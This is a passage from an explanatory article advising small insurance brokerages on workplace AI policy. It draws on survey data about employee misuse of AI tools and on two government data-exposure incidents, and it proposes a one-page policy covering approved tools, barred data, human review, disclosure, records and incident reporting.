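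A policy would have prevented this upload only if the temporary worker had read and followed it. Some of the authority's later measures don't depend on staff following a policy. The authority limited manual downloads from its grants system, tightened access permissions and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. With a download limit, the worker might never have had such a large file to upload. A brokerage could similarly let only one or two people export its whole client database.

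### What employees admit to

The best evidence on how employees behave comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, who answered anonymously.

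About half of the employees who used AI had put copyrighted material or company information, such as customer or financial details, into public AI tools. Fifty-six per cent had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it, and 63% had seen or heard of colleagues using it inappropriately.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, give separate figures for Australia:

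- 48% of employees who use AI had broken company policies with it
- 60% had hidden their use of AI
- 57% had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy
- 59% had made mistakes in their work because of it

Only 30% of Australian employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI use. The first figure in the list is a little uncertain, because the Australian summary in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a higher figure, 44%, which may combine several kinds of rule-breaking.

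These percentages include people who did something only once or twice. In the global results, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely. The other 42% did it at least sometimes, which would still be worrying in an office that sends insurance advice every day.

The survey also compared employees by what they said about their employer's rules. The table covers misuse such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools.

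| Employer's rules on generative AI, according to the employee | Employees who admitted misuse |
|---|---|
| A ban | 67% |
| A policy that guides its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The table shows more misuse at firms with AI policies, but the policies probably don't encourage it. An employee whose firm has no AI rules can't break them, and may not regard uploading a customer list as misuse. Some firms also write a policy or impose a ban because staff have already caused trouble.

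Differences in how much people use AI could also help explain the results. Suppose 68% of heavy users and 28% of light users misuse AI, whether or not their employer has a policy. If 70% of employees at firms with a policy are heavy users, 56% of all employees at those firms will misuse AI. If only 12.5% of employees at firms without a policy are heavy users, 33% of all employees there will misuse it. These rates would match the table even if policies had no effect. But the share of heavy users would have to differ greatly between the two groups of firms, so heavy use is probably only part of the explanation.

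The survey therefore can't show whether a policy reduces misuse. It does show that a policy alone is not enough to prevent it, since more than half of the employees who knew of a policy admitted to misuse.

Training had mixed results in the same survey. Employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to use it complacently or inappropriately (63% against 46%). Frequency of use didn't fully explain the second difference. The researchers suggest that trained people may trust AI too much or feel entitled to make their own rules. A brokerage that teaches staff to write better prompts should probably spend as much time showing them what a wrong comparison looks like.

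### How much does checking catch?

A policy that requires someone to check AI output depends on that person finding the errors. Self-reports show how often people skip the check, but not how many errors they would catch if they did it properly.

The Victorian case is a reason to have a second person read AI-assisted documents. The worker claimed to check and modify what ChatGPT produced, yet missed the contradiction about the doll. The legal officer, who had not written the report, saw that something was wrong. Authors can easily miss such errors because they know what the document is supposed to say.

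A second reader will still miss some errors. Suppose each of two brokers would miss three in ten errors in a policy comparison. If they missed errors independently, 9% would get past both. But because both are reading the same table, they'll tend to miss the same things, so the share that gets past both will be between 9% and 30%. A second reader helps more by checking the table against the insurer's wording than by rereading the table for anything that looks odd.

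People also tend to check a tool's work less carefully once it has been right many times in a row. In *AI should take the repetitive work, not the broker's judgment* (Wood, 2026), Veronica Grigg, who runs the brokerage Cowden, warned about what brokers stop checking. A principal can test for this by taking ten old comparisons, changing one important detail in each, such as the flood cover or an excess, and counting how many changes the staff find. If they find only six, the firm's review step needs work.

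Finding AI errors long afterwards is harder still. The Victorian department had senior staff review 796 cases handled by the worker's unit, and they found signs of ChatGPT in 100. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, and they couldn't settle the question because there was no record of what the worker had typed.

### Is a policy mere paper?

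Sceptics of written AI policies can point to how often brokers break a simpler written rule. The current Code requires brokers to contact clients at least 14 days before an insurance policy expires. Failures to do this accounted for 38% of the breaches in 2025, or about 2,060, even though the rule is short, sets a specific deadline and appears in a document that every subscriber knows. An AI policy requires harder things, such as judging whether a file is too sensitive to upload. A principal might also assume that having a policy solves the problem.

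Brokers handle far more than 2,060 renewals a year, though, so most renewals evidently meet the deadline. The Code's 14-day rule also lets the committee count late renewals. Without the rule, nobody would have recorded them, and the committee could not have identified renewals as the main problem. An AI policy could likewise help a principal see what goes wrong, even if some staff ignore parts of it.

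The main argument for making a policy the first control is that a principal can write one page in an afternoon without buying anything. With a policy, employees know whether they may use AI at all, which 56% of those in the global survey had apparently never settled. It also gives colleagues a reason to speak up, which the Victorian team lacked.

Blocking ChatGPT on office computers might be cheaper than a written policy, and it works even on staff who never read policies. But staff can still use ChatGPT on their phones, and those who would have used it safely at work lose a useful tool. The principal would also have to decide which tools to block, which is most of what the first clause of a policy would cover.

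Sceptics also object that people who break rules often know them, and this objection is largely right. The Victorian worker wanted to save time, as does a broker with eleven renewals due on 30 June. A written rule helps staff who don't know what is allowed, but does much less for those who know and are in a hurry. They need an approved tool about as quick as the forbidden one, and enough time to check its output.

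Lockton's *Emerging risk and insurance considerations from AI misuse and data exposure events* lists missing rules on sensitive data, too little training and overreliance on AI among the weaknesses that raise risk. Lockton is a large international brokerage that advises clients on AI risks and has a commercial interest in their worrying about them, but the two government cases support its list.

### A one-page policy for eight people

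A hypothetical brokerage has a principal, four brokers, two assistants and an office manager. It pays for a business account with one general chatbot and a specialist tool that compares policies. The principal has read both suppliers' terms and confirmed that neither uses clients' information to train its models. The following policy would fit on a page.

| Clause | What the policy tells staff | Failure it responds to |
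|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Use only our business chatbot account and our comparison tool. Ask the office manager before you try anything else, including a transcription app on your phone. | The Victorian department had no rules on AI tools and could not see what staff typed into ChatGPT. |
| Barred data | Put client files only into the comparison tool, and take out health, bank and identity details first. Never upload an exported client list. Removing names does not make a file safe for the chatbot. | The New South Wales worker uploaded a whole spreadsheet. The Victorian worker claimed to have removed identifying details. |
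| Human review | Before a comparison, summary or letter goes to a client, a broker who did not prepare it checks the limits, excesses, exclusions and conditions against the insurer's wording. | The Victorian worker missed the error about the doll, and 57% of Australian employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it. |
| Disclosure | Tell clients in the renewal letter where we use AI and who checks it. | Sixty per cent of Australian employees who use AI have hidden it at work, so a client may have no way of knowing. |
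| Records | Save the AI's output, the corrected version and the reviewer's initials in the client's file. | The Victorian reviewers could not tell which passages came from ChatGPT. |
| Owner | The principal is responsible for this policy, explains it to every new starter on the first day, including temporary staff, and updates it every six months. | The Victorian department briefed only managers. The New South Wales upload came from a temporary worker. |
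| Incidents | Tell the principal the same day if client data goes into the wrong tool or an AI mistake reaches a client. We will not punish an honest report. | The Victorian worker's colleagues knew for months, and the New South Wales authority took more than six months to tell the public. |

Connective's advice to mortgage brokers supports some of these clauses. It recommends paying for AI tools for better privacy and security, since most of the brokers it surveyed used free or basic plans. It also recommends accuracy checks and a named "AI champion", a role that only about one brokerage in twenty had filled. In an eight-person insurance brokerage, the principal is probably a better owner for the policy than a junior enthusiast, who can't easily tell the principal to stop using a personal account.

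The rule on barred data is the hardest to follow. Jonathan Weekes of the insurer BOXX argues in Insurance Business' *Brokers are embracing AI* (2026) that general chatbots weren't designed for the confidentiality that insurance requires. But a broker can't prepare the cabinet maker's renewal without its claims history, which includes the worker's back injury. Under this policy, the broker deletes the medical details and uploads the rest to the comparison tool. If deleting them would take longer than reading the file, the broker should read it without the tool.

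The review clause takes the most time. If the brokerage makes 600 AI comparisons a year and each check takes 15 minutes, checking takes 150 hours. The Community Broker Network's figure is five hours saved per broker per week, which would save the four brokers 960 hours over 48 weeks. Even half that saving would be well above the time spent on checks. However, the checks will bunch up in June, and the principal should expect staff to skip some unless someone else takes over part of their work. The clause also applies to the principal, whose letters other staff may not be used to reading.

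### What to tell clients

Clients seem relaxed about most of what this brokerage does with AI. Insurance News reports that in Vero's 2026 index, 72% of businesses were comfortable with AI comparing thousands of products and customising cover, and 64% accepted chatbots that answer questions about policies, renewals and claims.

Views on claims are different, but opposition is weaker than some summaries suggest. Forty per cent were comfortable with AI making judgments on claims, 27% were uncomfortable and 33% were neutral or unsure. Most of the last group may want to know more before deciding.

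Vero advises brokers to explain simply where and how they use AI, and to stress that people make the important decisions. Smaller businesses may just want clearer information about how their broker uses AI and what the safeguards are, according to Vero's *Balancing AI and Human Expertise in Business Insurance*. Josh Hamill, a general manager at the broking group Insurance Advisernet, went further, telling Insurance Business that there needs to be "complete transparency" about where the firm uses AI.

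Clients who are comfortable with AI may not want a notice about it, and the published figures don't show how many clients would read one, so the disclosure should be short. The cabinet maker's renewal letter might say: "We used AI to help compare these policies. A broker then checked the comparison against each insurer's wording. If you would rather we did not use AI on your file, please tell us."

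The second sentence has to be true. If a broker sends the letter without doing the check, the firm has misled its client and may also have got the flood cover wrong. The missing initials in the file will show that the check was skipped. The firm should also have someone ready to do the comparison by hand if a client accepts the offer in the third sentence.

Telling clients that AI was used doesn't replace explaining the cover. The Insurance Brokers Code Compliance Committee says brokers need to be able to show that they have clearly explained their advice, including exclusions and changes to cover. A client who knows that AI helped compare the policies may still not know that the cheaper one excludes floods.

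### When someone breaks the policy

Suppose an assistant pastes the cabinet maker's claims history into a personal chatbot account and reports it the same day. The principal has the assistant delete the conversation, checks whether the supplier's terms let it keep or use the text, works out whether the firm must notify anyone, and writes down what happened. This might take two hours. If the assistant says nothing, the firm may learn about it from the client a year later.

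Staff won't report their own AI use if they expect trouble. After the Victorian incident, the department's chief information officer emailed nearly 900 employees who had opened the ChatGPT website, asking for examples of constructive and safe use. Only ten replied. Some of the others may have had nothing to report or ignored the email, but an investigation into a colleague is a bad time to ask staff to come forward. A brokerage would do better to ask its staff what they use before anything goes wrong, and to let them admit to past use without consequences.

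The principal should also record why each incident happened. Insurance News reports that insurers blamed staff negligence or error for 77% of their 70,325 breaches of the insurers' code in 2024–25, and that the committee monitoring the code urged them to look for the underlying causes instead. If the assistant used a personal account because the approved tool couldn't read scanned documents, the firm needs a tool that can read them, because a reminder about the policy won't help much.
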